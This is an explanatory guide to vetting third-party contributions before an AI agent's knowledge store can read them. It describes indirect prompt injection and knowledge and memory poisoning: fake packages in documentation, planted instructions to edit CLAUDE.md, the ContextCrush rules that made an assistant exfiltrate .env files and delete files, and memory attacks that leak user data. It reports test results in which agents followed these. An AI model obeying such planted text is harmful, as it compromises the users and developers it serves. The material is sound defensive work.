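# Reviewing third-party contributions to an AI agent's knowledge base before the agent can read them

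## How outside contributions reach an agent and what they can do there

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as searching for information, calling other software, writing files or sending messages. The model's training text ends at some date, so the agent has to look up anything newer. It also has to look up most information about a particular company's products. The texts an agent can search or load are its knowledge store. This could be an index of help articles, a public registry of software documentation, or notes the agent saved in an earlier session.

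Outsiders write much of this material. Customers answer each other in forums, suppliers send manuals, and volunteers correct documentation. A contribution is any addition, change or deletion in the knowledge store that comes from someone outside the organisation running the agent. It becomes an entry once the agent can read it. Deletions count because removing a warning from a manual can do as much damage as adding bad advice. Reviewing contributions means holding them where the agent cannot read them, checking them, and then approving or rejecting them. Open-source projects have long done something similar with code, and websites with comments. Here, though, the reader is software that may act on the text within seconds while nobody watches.

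A hypothetical software company has a support agent that answers customers' questions and can carry out simple tasks in their accounts. The company receives 2,000 outside contributions a week. A person always reads the 200 that touch high-consequence content, such as payments or access rights, and software screens the other 1,800. In this example, 4 of those 1,800 are hostile, or one in 450.

### From a document to an answer

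A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the company cannot give it the whole knowledge store with every question. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches the store for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question.

The work starts with indexing. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and runs each passage through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, a vector. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a customer asks how to move a subscription to another card, the system turns the question into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with the vector *p* of every stored passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

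sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The system takes the N highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, and adds them to the context window with the question and the company's standing instructions. The model then writes its answer from all of this.

That formula scores a passage only on closeness of subject, regardless of whether it is true, who wrote it or when. The model then receives the company's instructions, the customer's question and a stranger's paragraph as one run of text. Developers can put labels around the retrieved passages, and training can teach a model to give them less authority, but keeping them separate from the instructions is a learned tendency and can fail.

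Some agents skip the similarity search and fetch a document by name. Coding agents, which write and change software, often do this. SC Media's *How coding agents are changing application risk*, a sponsored article, describes the ordinary task of fixing a program's faulty use of an API (the set of commands through which one program uses another). The agent may consult the code, search public documentation, inspect a problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub, and then edit the source files, all in one run. The text it retrieves can therefore influence the changes it makes, and a person may see only the summary.

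### Instructions and false statements

A hostile contribution can contain instructions meant to make the agent obey whoever wrote them instead of its user or operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the support example, a troubleshooting article might contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to send customers to an outside site. The SC Media article attributes the weakness to training that rewards helpfulness, including following instructions, in systems that also retrieve more text in order to help. A human developer can recognise a stale blog post or ignore a step that makes no sense, and tends to become more sceptical as the possible damage grows.

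The other harm needs no instruction at all. An article can give the wrong number of days before the company deletes a closed account, and the agent will repeat it to customers or act on it. Poisoning is the word for both: putting content into a knowledge store in order to change what the agent says or does, by instructions or by false statements. (Honest contributors get things wrong too, and the customer who loses an account won't care which it was.)

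Injected commands and false statements call for different checks. Help articles rarely address a machine, so a filter or a reader has some chance of spotting an injected command without knowing the product. A false statement looks exactly like a true one, so somebody has to know the fact or look it up. Technical documentation is harder still to check because it consists largely of instructions, such as to install a package, add a line or change a setting, and an attacker can base a normal-looking step on a false premise.

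A stored entry is also worse than a single bad message. A hostile message in a chat affects that conversation. An entry stays until somebody removes it, and it reaches every user whose question retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. The expected number of altered answers is roughly

*n* × *r* × *s*

where *n* is the number of relevant questions that users ask while the entry is in the store, *r* the share of those questions for which the search returns the entry, and *s* the share of those cases in which the model goes along with it. If customers ask about changing cards 40 times a day, the entry stays for 30 days, and *r* and *s* are both one half, a single contribution alters about 300 answers. Those numbers are made up, but *n* keeps growing for as long as nobody notices.

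### PoisonedRAG and the work around it

The factors *r* and *s* correspond to two conditions set out in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024), on which much of the research on poisoned knowledge stores builds. The search has to return the planted text for the attacker's target question, and the text, once in context, has to steer the model to the attacker's chosen answer. A text that merely repeats the question may rank high without changing the answer, and a persuasive paragraph on the wrong subject won't be retrieved. *PoisonedRAG* treats finding texts that meet both conditions as an optimisation problem. With five malicious texts for each target question in a store of millions, the system gave the attacker's answer in 90 percent of attempts. The size of the store gave little protection, presumably because a planted text competes only with passages about the same question.

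The paper describes its attack as the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG, but closely related work existed. *RevPRAG* (2024), a later paper on detecting such attacks, lists it alongside 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. In the attack Greshake and colleagues describe, an attacker plants a little text on a website that the system then retrieves. Zhong and colleagues altered individual tokens (the word fragments that models process) to bring a text closer to a set of likely questions.

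The 90 percent figure is now out of date, and it always depended on a condition. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among those the search returns. If the search returns five passages and each supports one answer or the other, the attacker needs three. The same paper introduces CorruptRAG, one of several later attacks that need only one document, so a defender can't rely on the number of planted documents to detect an attack.

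### The Context Hub test

Context Hub illustrates the whole route from an outsider's text to a changed file. Andrew Ng, the founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, announced it in his letter *Context for Coding Agents* as a way to stop agents from writing code against outdated interfaces. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose knowledge ended in May 2025. When he asked it for code that calls OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it used an older OpenAI interface instead of the one OpenAI recommends, which was already a year old but had far fewer examples in the training data. Ng had been writing documentation for his agents by hand, and over a weekend he and Rohit Prsad built a system so that other developers wouldn't have to. If an organisation blocked all such documentation, its agents would go back to making these mistakes.

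Anyone can contribute to *Context Hub*, according to the project's own description, preserved in its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A contributor submits a plain text file as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or close. After a merge, the document goes to a public server. A developer's agent searches the catalogue, requests a document by name and receives it in its context window. It does this through either a command or a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. By 20 March 2026 the project had 10,636 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

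The attacker's first condition in PoisonedRAG, getting the malicious text retrieved, is met almost automatically here because an agent that needs the Stripe document requests it directly. The attacker therefore doesn't need to supply a majority of five competing passages.

Mickey Shmueli, a developer, tested the arrangement in March 2026 and published the results as LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. LAP is his open-source alternative to Context Hub. It compiles documentation from official specifications and takes no community contributions, so he had something to gain from a bad result. He discloses this at the end of the write-up.

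He wrote two poisoned guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which builds payment pages. Each guide required an extra Python package that did not exist, and included it in the installation command, import lines and code examples. Each also instructed the agent to record the package as a project requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads when it works on a project. The wording proposed for Stripe cited a payment card industry security standard as the reason for the requirement. Each guide contained both harms, a false claim that the package is necessary and an instruction to write the claim down, and neither would look very strange in an integration guide.

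Shmueli ran Context Hub's build command on his own machine and had its MCP server deliver the poisoned documents from disk instead of submitting them to the live registry. The agent still received the same structure through the same tool. This was the responsible way to run the test, but it means the test starts after the merge. It measures what agents do with a poisoned entry and doesn't show how often a maintainer would have approved one.

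The test covered three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest), four effort levels, which govern how much reasoning a model does, and the two interfaces. Each combination had ten runs, for a total of 240. Every run took place in an isolated container, and between runs a script emptied the working directory and restored a minimal CLAUDE.md. Another script searched the project's list of required packages, its Python files and CLAUDE.md for the exact name of the fake package. The package existed nowhere else, so a match almost certainly came from the planted guide, and the missing control group matters little. Counting warnings by exact string matching is less reliable, since a model can word a warning in many ways.

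Each row below covers 40 runs.

| Model and interface | Fake package in the code and package list | Fake package in CLAUDE.md | Warning in the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the fake package into the project every time and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet gave warnings in nearly half its runs, but the package still got into the code in 35 of 80. Some runs produced both a warning and the poisoned file, so a warning protects a project only if somebody reads it before the next step.

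Opus never put the package into code in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent if the runs are treated as alike. But in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it recorded the package in CLAUDE.md as a project dependency, without installing it. Across all models, agents changed CLAUDE.md in 132 runs and put the package into code in 115. The change to CLAUDE.md also lasts longer, because developers normally save that file to the project's shared history. Every colleague who copies the project, and every later agent session that reads the file, then gets the requirement. Deleting the original document from the registry would not remove it from those copies.

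Higher reasoning effort helped in some cases but not in others. Sonnet put the package into code in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. For Opus on Plaid, warnings rose from 5 in 10 runs at the lowest effort to 10 in 10 at the highest. On Stripe, however, Opus changed CLAUDE.md in one of ten runs at low effort and six of ten at high effort. With only ten runs per condition, these differences are weak evidence. LAP suggests that an unfamiliar product like Plaid prompts more caution, while Stripe has so many real add-ons that another seems plausible, but it notes that the two guides also differed in structure.

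The set-up favoured the attack somewhat. Shmueli's system prompt told the agent to always look up documentation in Context Hub and to follow the setup steps it found. The instruction to look up documentation is realistic, because Ng recommends prompting agents to use the tool. The instruction to follow the setup steps removes a little of any caution the model would otherwise have shown, and a prompt that required a check on every new package might have produced much lower numbers. The write-up also names the models only by tier. The percentages describe some Claude models of early 2026 under one prompt and don't transfer to a support agent built on something else.

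Shmueli did not register a malicious package, so no developer could install one. If an attacker had registered it, the ordinary installation command would have run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* provides separate evidence that agents install untrusted packages. It describes researchers whose package reported back from inside a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and from a few dozen more organisations over time. The records of what had started each installation pointed to coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the documents either.

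### The review record

A maintainer had to merge every pull request to Context Hub, but it is unclear how carefully anyone reviewed them. Shmueli found that documentation changes merged within hours and that some core team members merged their own almost at once. Three security contributions sat open without a review: a proposal to verify the integrity of content, another to replace an identifier derived from the user's hardware, and a fix for a flaw that could expose files outside the intended folder. A detailed vulnerability report of 12 March was assigned to a team member but had no public reply. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, relaying an article in The Register, quotes Shmueli as having found no evidence of automated scanning for executable instructions or package references, though he added that he couldn't say for certain what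 happened internally. LAP goes further than Shmueli, claiming that no validation occurs at any stage.

Two other details in the write-up don't match the record. Shmueli writes that the project had no SECURITY.md, the file that explains how to report vulnerabilities. Ecosyste.ms lists one in a record from the early hours of 20 March, the first day of his audit. The maintainers had changed the repository about an hour before that record, so he may have looked just before the file appeared. He also writes that Context Hub lets agents annotate documents for other agents, but the project describes annotations as local notes, and *Context for Coding Agents* presents sharing between agents as a plan. Neither discrepancy affects the 240 runs, whose files and transcripts he published, but they are a reason to treat his description of the maintainers with more care than his counts.

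There is little public record of what the maintainers have changed since Shmueli tested version 0.1.3. DepScope's *@aisuite/chub* (2026), a page in a catalogue of software packages, shows version 0.1.4 and a last update on 27 April 2026, but does not list the changes. It also shows no known vulnerabilities, which is weak reassurance because such listings track reported flaws in a package's code, and the weakness here is in the documents the package delivers. It is unclear whether anyone now scans submissions for planted packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes ContextCrush, a similar flaw in Upstash's documentation service Context7. Upstash acted faster and, according to LAP, published a fix on 23 February 2026.

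### What a review could have stopped

A simple review would have caught these two guides. Both named a package that did not exist, and software can look up every package name in a submission in about a second. Both also contained text telling the agent to edit the project's own instruction file, which a guide to a payment interface rarely needs to do. A rule that sends any such text to a human reviewer would have held back the part that got past even Opus.

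The first check would be less useful against a real attacker, who has to register the package to run any code, because the lookup would then succeed. The reviewer would also need to ask how old the package is, who owns it, and whether Stripe's own documentation mentions it. LAP recommends a similar check for the documents themselves. At the time of the test, a contributor could simply declare a document official, and LAP proposes that contributors prove control of the company's web domain instead. That would stop a stranger from posing as Stripe, but it would not prevent a mistake by Stripe or stop an attacker who had taken over an account there.

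False information is harder to catch when it doesn't look unusual. A guide might contain no strange package or odd instruction, only a setting that switches off a check on incoming payments. A filter for commands would miss it. The reviewer would have to know the interface or test the code, which is a lot to ask of a small team with a thousand documents to review, each about a different interface.

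Review also misses content that doesn't pass through it. A Context Hub agent can attach a note to a document without a pull request, and the note reappears whenever that agent fetches the document again. An agent that has read a poisoned web page could presumably save the page's false claims in such a note. Introducing review also doesn't undo the changes that agents have already made to CLAUDE.md files.

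One way to avoid the trouble is to accept no community content, as LAP does. Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*, which reposts the opening of an InfoWorld report, leans toward this approach and treats the use of non-authoritative sources as the larger problem. But agents would then miss knowledge that official specifications leave out, such as the workarounds Ng wanted them to remember. A company that wants that knowledge but doesn't trust the registry's maintainers can keep its own copy of the documents, review each change and let its agents read only the copy. The copy will lag behind the registry by however long the review takes.

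The harm from a missed contribution depends on the agent's model. If the screen at the invented support company catches nine in ten of the 4 hostile contributions that arrive each week, about 21 poisoned entries a year still enter the store. Many of those might have no effect on a model that behaved as Opus did with the fake package in code, but with a model that behaved like Haiku, each would take effect whenever the agent retrieved it to answer a question.

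## Finding every route in and sorting contributions by risk

A review protects an agent only from text that is reviewed, so the support company has to know all its write paths before it designs any checks. A write path is any route by which text can enter the knowledge store or the agent's context window. Teams usually remember the routes they built, such as the help-article editor, and forget those that came with a product they bought.

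Working backwards from the agent is easier. The company records everything that entered the context window during a few dozen real tasks. For each passage, somebody asks which program put it there, where that program got it, and who outside the company could have changed it. They then check the settings of every connector and tool for sources the sample missed. Last, they put a harmless made-up word in each suspected source, such as a test ticket or a profile name, and ask the agent about it a day later. If the agent can find the word, the route is open. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia similarly advises starting with where AI systems keep information between sessions and what they may then do with it.

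The company also needs to know whether each write path allows review before the agent reads the text. That usually requires a staging area, where contributions wait for approval in a store the agent can't read.

| Write path | How outside text gets in | Can a review come first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads and forum posts | A customer or volunteer submits text through a form | Yes, the form can write to the staging area |
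| Crawlers | A program copies outside pages on a schedule | Yes, if every changed page counts as a new contribution |
| Synchronised wikis and ticket systems | A connector copies each edit and deletion, often within minutes | Yes for the stored copy, no for the ticket the agent is answering |
| Supplier feeds | A supplier's system sends manuals and updates | Yes |
| Documentation registries | The agent requests a document from somebody else's collection | Only if the company keeps its own reviewed copy |
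| Metadata and settings fields | Titles, tags, author names and instruction boxes travel with a document | Yes in the company's own systems; in a live outside service, only the operator can do it |
| Live web fetches | The agent opens a page in the middle of a task | No, the company can only limit the sites and filter what comes back |
| Agent memory | The agent saves a note after reading outside text | Not before the agent reads the outside text, but a review can hold the note before a later session loads it |

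### ContextCrush and the field beside the document

Metadata and settings are easy to leave off a list of routes into the knowledge base because people don't think of them as documents. ContextCrush, the flaw in Upstash's documentation service Context7, came from one such field, called Custom Rules, where a library's maintainer could advise AI assistants on how to use the documentation. Context7 sent those rules to coding agents word for word, through the same MCP server as the documentation.

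According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker needed only a GitHub account to register a new library, write hostile rules for it and wait for a developer's agent to look it up. Researchers at Noma Labs, who found the flaw, showed an assistant searching for .env files, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The assistant sent the contents to an outside repository, then deleted local files, supposedly to clean up. Even a careful review of all the library's documentation would have found nothing wrong with it.

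The disclosure came on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

An official vulnerability record followed on 18 August, six months after the disclosure. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), a page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists Context7 through version 2.1.2 as affected. It shows a severity score of 6.4 out of 10, which is medium, although Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical. The security company VulnCheck set that score, and NIST, which runs the database, has not set its own.

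Part of the disagreement may come from how the scoring works. The rating in VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* records no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. That is accurate, but "medium" is little reassurance to a company whose agent is one of those connected systems. A company that relied on vulnerability records to find its write paths would have learned of this one half a year late.

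The support company therefore has to list fields as well as documents. A help article's title, tags, author display name and image descriptions might enter the context window, and a customer can often edit at least one of them.

### Pages the agent opens while it works

A staging area can't hold a page that the agent fetches in the middle of a task. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured the resulting risk for agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. These agents can be poisoned, although one might expect so many searches to dilute a single bad page.

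The dilution is smaller than expected because the searches keep returning the same pages. The study ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages they retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. On nearly every topic, some of these pages came up for several differently worded questions. An attacker can look for a thread that comes up often and add a comment, without guessing anybody's exact question.

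To avoid polluting the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one page. The search returned that page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the system. When it did, 38 to 51 percent of the reports named the invented product or business. These correspond to the factors *r* and *s* in the estimate of altered answers. For Co-STORM:

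0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

About 31 percent of all Co-STORM reports contained the planted name, and the range across the three systems was 22 to 37 percent. The paper's headline figure of 38 to 51 percent covers only runs where the search returned the altered page. An invented roadside-assistance firm got into reports much more easily than an invented cryptocurrency.

The attack still worked when the systems read whole threads instead of snippets. With about 130 words added at the end of complete Reddit threads, up to three per topic, 18 to 31 percent of reports mentioned the invention. That position put the attacker at a disadvantage because these systems cut off long texts. However, all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and nobody in the study had to get a comment past a moderator.

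The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because they would have had to post the poisoned text publicly, so they could only count citations. About 12 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations went to sites with user-generated content, while OpenAI's system cited only three such pages in 176 reports. These figures suggest that the two systems differ greatly in exposure, though a system can also use a page without citing it.

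The threat also exists outside simulations. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised such attempts in their own threads and changed how they moderated. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and an invented compound turned up in 46 of the reports.

Blocking eight large sites with user-generated content stops this attack on those sites, but not on smaller forums. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures what first-hand experience adds to a report. They also tried filtering individual snippets, but this worked poorly, partly because the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments.

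A support agent has narrower needs than a research agent, so the company can usually replace live fetching with a crawler that copies chosen sites into the staging area. The agent then reads only approved copies. If a task needs a live page, the company can remove the agent's permission to change customers' accounts for the rest of that task.

### When reading turns into writing

Many agents save notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or a solution that worked. As with Context Hub's notes, text from a hostile page can enter the store this way without a contributor submitting it, and the store's records may list only the agent as the author.

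Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 threat model from the security company Forcepoint, gives the example of a travel assistant that opens a web page about bad weather. Text on the page that human visitors can't see presents an unknown firm as the official provider of emergency bookings. The software that converts the page to plain text keeps the hidden words, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user needs help with a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends that firm.

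An attacker may not need a web page if many users share one memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called MINJA. The attacker asks an ordinary question about one patient's records and adds a false note that the data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent uses that note to work through the question, then saves the question and its own reasoning as an example. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes until the saved question looks normal and only the reasoning contains the false step. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, imitates it and looks up the wrong patient.

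Across three kinds of agent, MINJA got its records into memory in 98.2 percent of attempts on average and produced the attacker's reasoning in 76.8 percent. Researchers disagree about how well the attack would work in a working system.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried the attack on a health-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six harmless records already in it, two of them about the targeted patient. The existing records reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does or says what the attacker wanted, from 62 percent to 6.67 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 53 percent to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The agent retrieved only three examples at a time, so genuine records could crowd out the planted ones.

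This large drop from a very small change suggests that a well-stocked memory gives some protection against poisoning. But the experiment used only one pair of patients, and the agent chose its examples by counting differing characters instead of comparing meaning, which favoured genuine questions about the same patient. Llama also still accepted the poisoned records almost every time, so they stayed in the store even though the answers were correct.

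Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, consider it less realistic to assume that attackers are users who share a memory with their victims. They start instead from a trusted user whose assistant reads one hostile email. The email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. The instruction does nothing until the user discusses a topic such as money or health, then makes the assistant send the details to the attacker. In the worst cases, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time with GPT-5 mini and 100 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Planted memories still worked after 100 harmless sessions. However, the attacker in this study knew the assistant's standing instructions and the design of its memory.

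*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who lacks most of that knowledge. The attacker practises on a home-made copy, sends a single email and gets no feedback. The attack counted as a success only if the victim's agent saved a false memory, left it out of its reply to the user and acted on it in a later session. It succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, a personal agent, with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. So the weakness doesn't depend on shared memory or an empty store. However, all these results come from researchers' own test systems, and Kasabji told IT Pro that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely.

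The support company can't dismiss MINJA's assumptions, because its agent's users are outsiders, and they share a memory if the agent learns from one customer's ticket to help the next.

That also limits which defences fit. Piet and colleagues tested a rule that blocks all memory writes for the rest of a session once the agent has read outside text. An email assistant loses some useful notes under this rule, but a support agent would end up with no memory, because it reads a customer's words in every session. They also tested storing only what the user typed, but in a support setting that is the text outsiders wrote.

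Labels are more promising. The software marks every note that the agent writes after reading outside text, and an agent that loads a marked note can't send messages for the rest of the session. The email attack never succeeded under this rule, but the assistant can't send email in many ordinary sessions, so a person has to step in. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly proposes tracing each memory back to its sources and blocking sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted one. A support agent under such a rule could still answer customers, but a person would have to approve refunds.

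### Scoring a memory before saving it

Faizan proposes a gate between the agent and its long-term memory. Software scores each note for risk, and if the score is high, it rejects the note, holds it for confirmation or marks it as untrusted. The score takes into account the source's reputation, and an unknown web page is among the least reputable sources. Wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", adds 30 points. A domain, contact or vendor that the organisation has never dealt with adds another 30. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and the software holds the note until a user decides. Any change to a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions or security contacts, adds 20 whatever its source.

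Under these rules, the hidden travel text scores 80 points for its phrasing, its unknown domain and its claim about a vendor, not counting its source. An attacker who has read the list would avoid that phrasing and state a plain fact.

The threat model gives no error rates. Its demonstration program, which Faizan labels a proof of concept, shows how easily such rules go wrong. The program gives 25 points to any note that a user hasn't confirmed and another 25 to any note with a word like "support" or "booking", and it treats a score of 50 as risky. With these rules, a software company's support agent would block most of its own legitimate notes.

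More elaborate checks also have trouble. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that the memory checker A-MemGuard wrongly flagged about 40 to 48 percent of harmless records in several tests on hospital data. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that uses several stored experiences, each of which passes as harmless and does damage only in combination with the others. Checking notes one at a time would not catch it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats a note that gets through.

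For the support company, the simplest choice is not to let the agent save notes from customers' tickets. If a solution is worth keeping, the agent can submit it to the staging area as a draft, which counts as an outside contribution.

### Knowing the contributor

Contributions that can be held in the staging area now need to be sorted by risk, because nobody has time to examine 2,000 a week equally closely. Each one is assigned to a risk tier, a class of contributions that get the same checks. The tier depends on how well the company knows the contributor and what would happen if the entry were wrong or hostile.

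To answer the question about the contributor, the company needs provenance, which is a record of who wrote a piece of content, where it came from and how it has changed. A popular account is not enough, because attackers can manipulate reputation signals on GitHub and trust scores on Context7, as Noma's researchers pointed out. A contract with a supplier, or proof that the sender controls the supplier's web domain, is harder to fake.

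A digital signature provides stronger proof. The supplier's software computes a short fingerprint of the document and signs it with a secret key. The company checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies this to knowledge stores for US government services. The system rejects forged documents and gives each accepted source a trust value *t*, from 1.0 for federal law to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for material of unknown origin. It then ranks passages by trust as well as closeness of subject:

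score(*q*, *p*) = sim(*q*, *p*) × *t*^α

The setting α controls how much trust affects the ranking, and a value of zero gives the ordinary ranking. Sensitive questions also have a minimum, such as 0.8 for legal and medical ones.

This is a drawback for a company that values its community. Suppose a forum post with *t* = 0.3 contains the only known workaround for a fault and closely matches a customer's question, with a similarity of 0.90. With α = 1, its score is 0.27. An official page that barely touches the subject, with a similarity of 0.34 and *t* = 0.8, scores 0.272 and ranks above it. A smaller α reduces this effect but also helps hostile forum posts rank higher.

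Patil tested the system with 500 passages, 63 hostile documents and 200 questions. The full system allowed no successful attacks and flagged no harmless documents. Signatures alone stopped outsiders and forgers, but attackers who held a valid key still succeeded in 8 to 11 percent of cases, the same rate as with no defence. A valid signature shows that someone signed the document with the supplier's key and that nobody has altered it since. The signer could still be an employee who made a mistake or someone who stole the key.

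Content checks stopped the key holders by comparing each new document with trusted ones on the same subject and looking for contradictions or missing support. In this test, the checks alone also blocked every outsider, so the perfect result is of little help in judging how much signatures add.

There are other reasons for caution. The attacks may have been easy to stop, since only 8 to 13 percent succeeded against the undefended system, compared with 90 percent for PoisonedRAG. The results also stayed perfect at every threshold Patil tried. He takes this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the test was too easy to reveal differences between good and bad settings. Patil also simulated the signatures and the two rival defences in the comparison.

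RAGShield failed when an insider edited documents that were already in the store. Changing one number in each of 20 passages produced wrong answers for 17.5 percent of questions, because the content checks examined only new documents. Patil suggests recording every approved document's fingerprint and requiring new approval when the fingerprint changes. The support company gets the same protection by treating each edit as a new contribution.

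Patil also proposes that if a share *p* of the documents carries valid signatures, an outsider's success rate should be at most (1 − *p*) times the undefended rate. This bound holds when every document must be signed (*p* = 1), but it is doubtful at lower values, for the same reason that a large store gave little protection against PoisonedRAG. For example, signatures on all the installation manuals don't help much if the store accepts unsigned posts about changing cards.

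Most customers will never sign a forum post, and Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system either. He instead gives unsigned documents partial trust, up to 0.5 for one fetched over an encrypted connection from the right web address and up to 0.8 for one that several official sources support. For the support company, signatures make sense for a handful of suppliers, with address checks and account history for everyone else.

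### Weighing the damage and setting the tiers

The possible damage should count for more than the contributor's standing. An attacker using a trusted supplier's stolen account can do as much harm as a stranger, and probably more, since people question the supplier less. So in the example, a person reviews anything that touches an install command, payment details or a security contact, whoever sent it. A wrong answer about the colour of a menu can be corrected after someone complains.

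| Tier | Contributions a week | Checks before the agent can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High consequence, any contributor | 200 | Check of origin; lookup of every package, payment address and contact; a person reads and decides |
| Ordinary content, known contributor | 1,800 together with the tier below | Check of signature or account; automatic screening |
| Ordinary content, unknown contributor | (included above) | Automatic screening with a stricter threshold; lower trust value and an expiry date on approval |

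Software can sort contributions with fairly crude rules. It looks for commands, package names, account numbers, web addresses and phone numbers, and compares each edit with the existing entry to catch risky deletions. For example, a customer who removes the sentence "we never ask for your card number by email" has submitted no suspicious text, but the change belongs in the high-consequence tier. The category that a contributor picks from a menu should only be able to move a contribution to a higher tier.

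An attacker who learns the rules will try to stay out of the top tier, perhaps by describing a dangerous setting in plain words instead of giving a command. This is one reason the example leaves 4 hostile contributions among the ordinary ones. A real company would have to estimate its own number by having people read a random sample.

The example also assumes that the company has closed the routes it can't review. The agent doesn't open outside pages live or save notes from tickets, and all 2,000 contributions, including changed fields and deletions, go to the staging area first. The only unreviewed route left is the message the agent is currently answering.

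## Holding and cleaning a contribution before it is indexed

Suppose a customer uploads a PDF guide to moving a subscription from one card to another. The guide concerns payments, so a person at the support company has to read it. The whole path looks like this:

1. The upload form saves the file in the staging area, with the account it came from and the time.
2. An extractor, a program that pulls text out of files, produces plain text.
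3. A cleaning program takes out hidden elements and unusual characters and keeps a list of what it took out.
4. Software compares the result with the version the agent can read now, if there is one, and marks every addition and deletion.
5. After automatic screening, a person approves or rejects the text.
6. A publishing program indexes the approved text and removes the old version in the same operation, so that a search can't return both.

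The company has to use permissions to keep the agent out of the staging area, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ignore unapproved documents. The agent's credentials give it access only to the live index. The form can add files to the staging area but can't change them later, and only the publishing program can write to the live index. Staged text can still leak to the agent in ways that are easy to overlook, such as a company-wide search tool that covers the staging area or a notification email that quotes the upload in a mailbox the agent reads. The company can test for such leaks by putting a made-up word in a staged contribution, as it did to find write paths.

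The Amazon Web Services guide *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* describes a workflow that keeps uploads and cleaned text in separate storage buckets and feeds only the cleaned text to the knowledge base. A second workflow sends suspicious files to another bucket for human review. This keeps a file out of the index only if the original is also removed from the bucket that feeds the index.

The comparison in step 4 should cover the last version that a person read as well as the latest one. Otherwise an attacker can turn a correct instruction into a wrong one through ten small edits, each of which looks harmless next to the one before.

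### Approving a text instead of a file name

Many content systems attach an approval to a name, such as "article 4127", so the approval still stands if somebody later edits the article. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a paper about large shared data stores, describes how an attacker with write access to the staging area can exploit this by passing the check with clean data, then swapping the files before publication.

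The remedy is to approve a cryptographic hash of the text. A hash is the kind of short fingerprint that a digital signature also uses, and nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same hash. When the reviewer approves a text *t*, the system stores *h* = H(*t*). Just before publication, the publishing program computes the hash of the text *t*′ that it is about to index, and it goes ahead only if

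H(*t*′) = *h*

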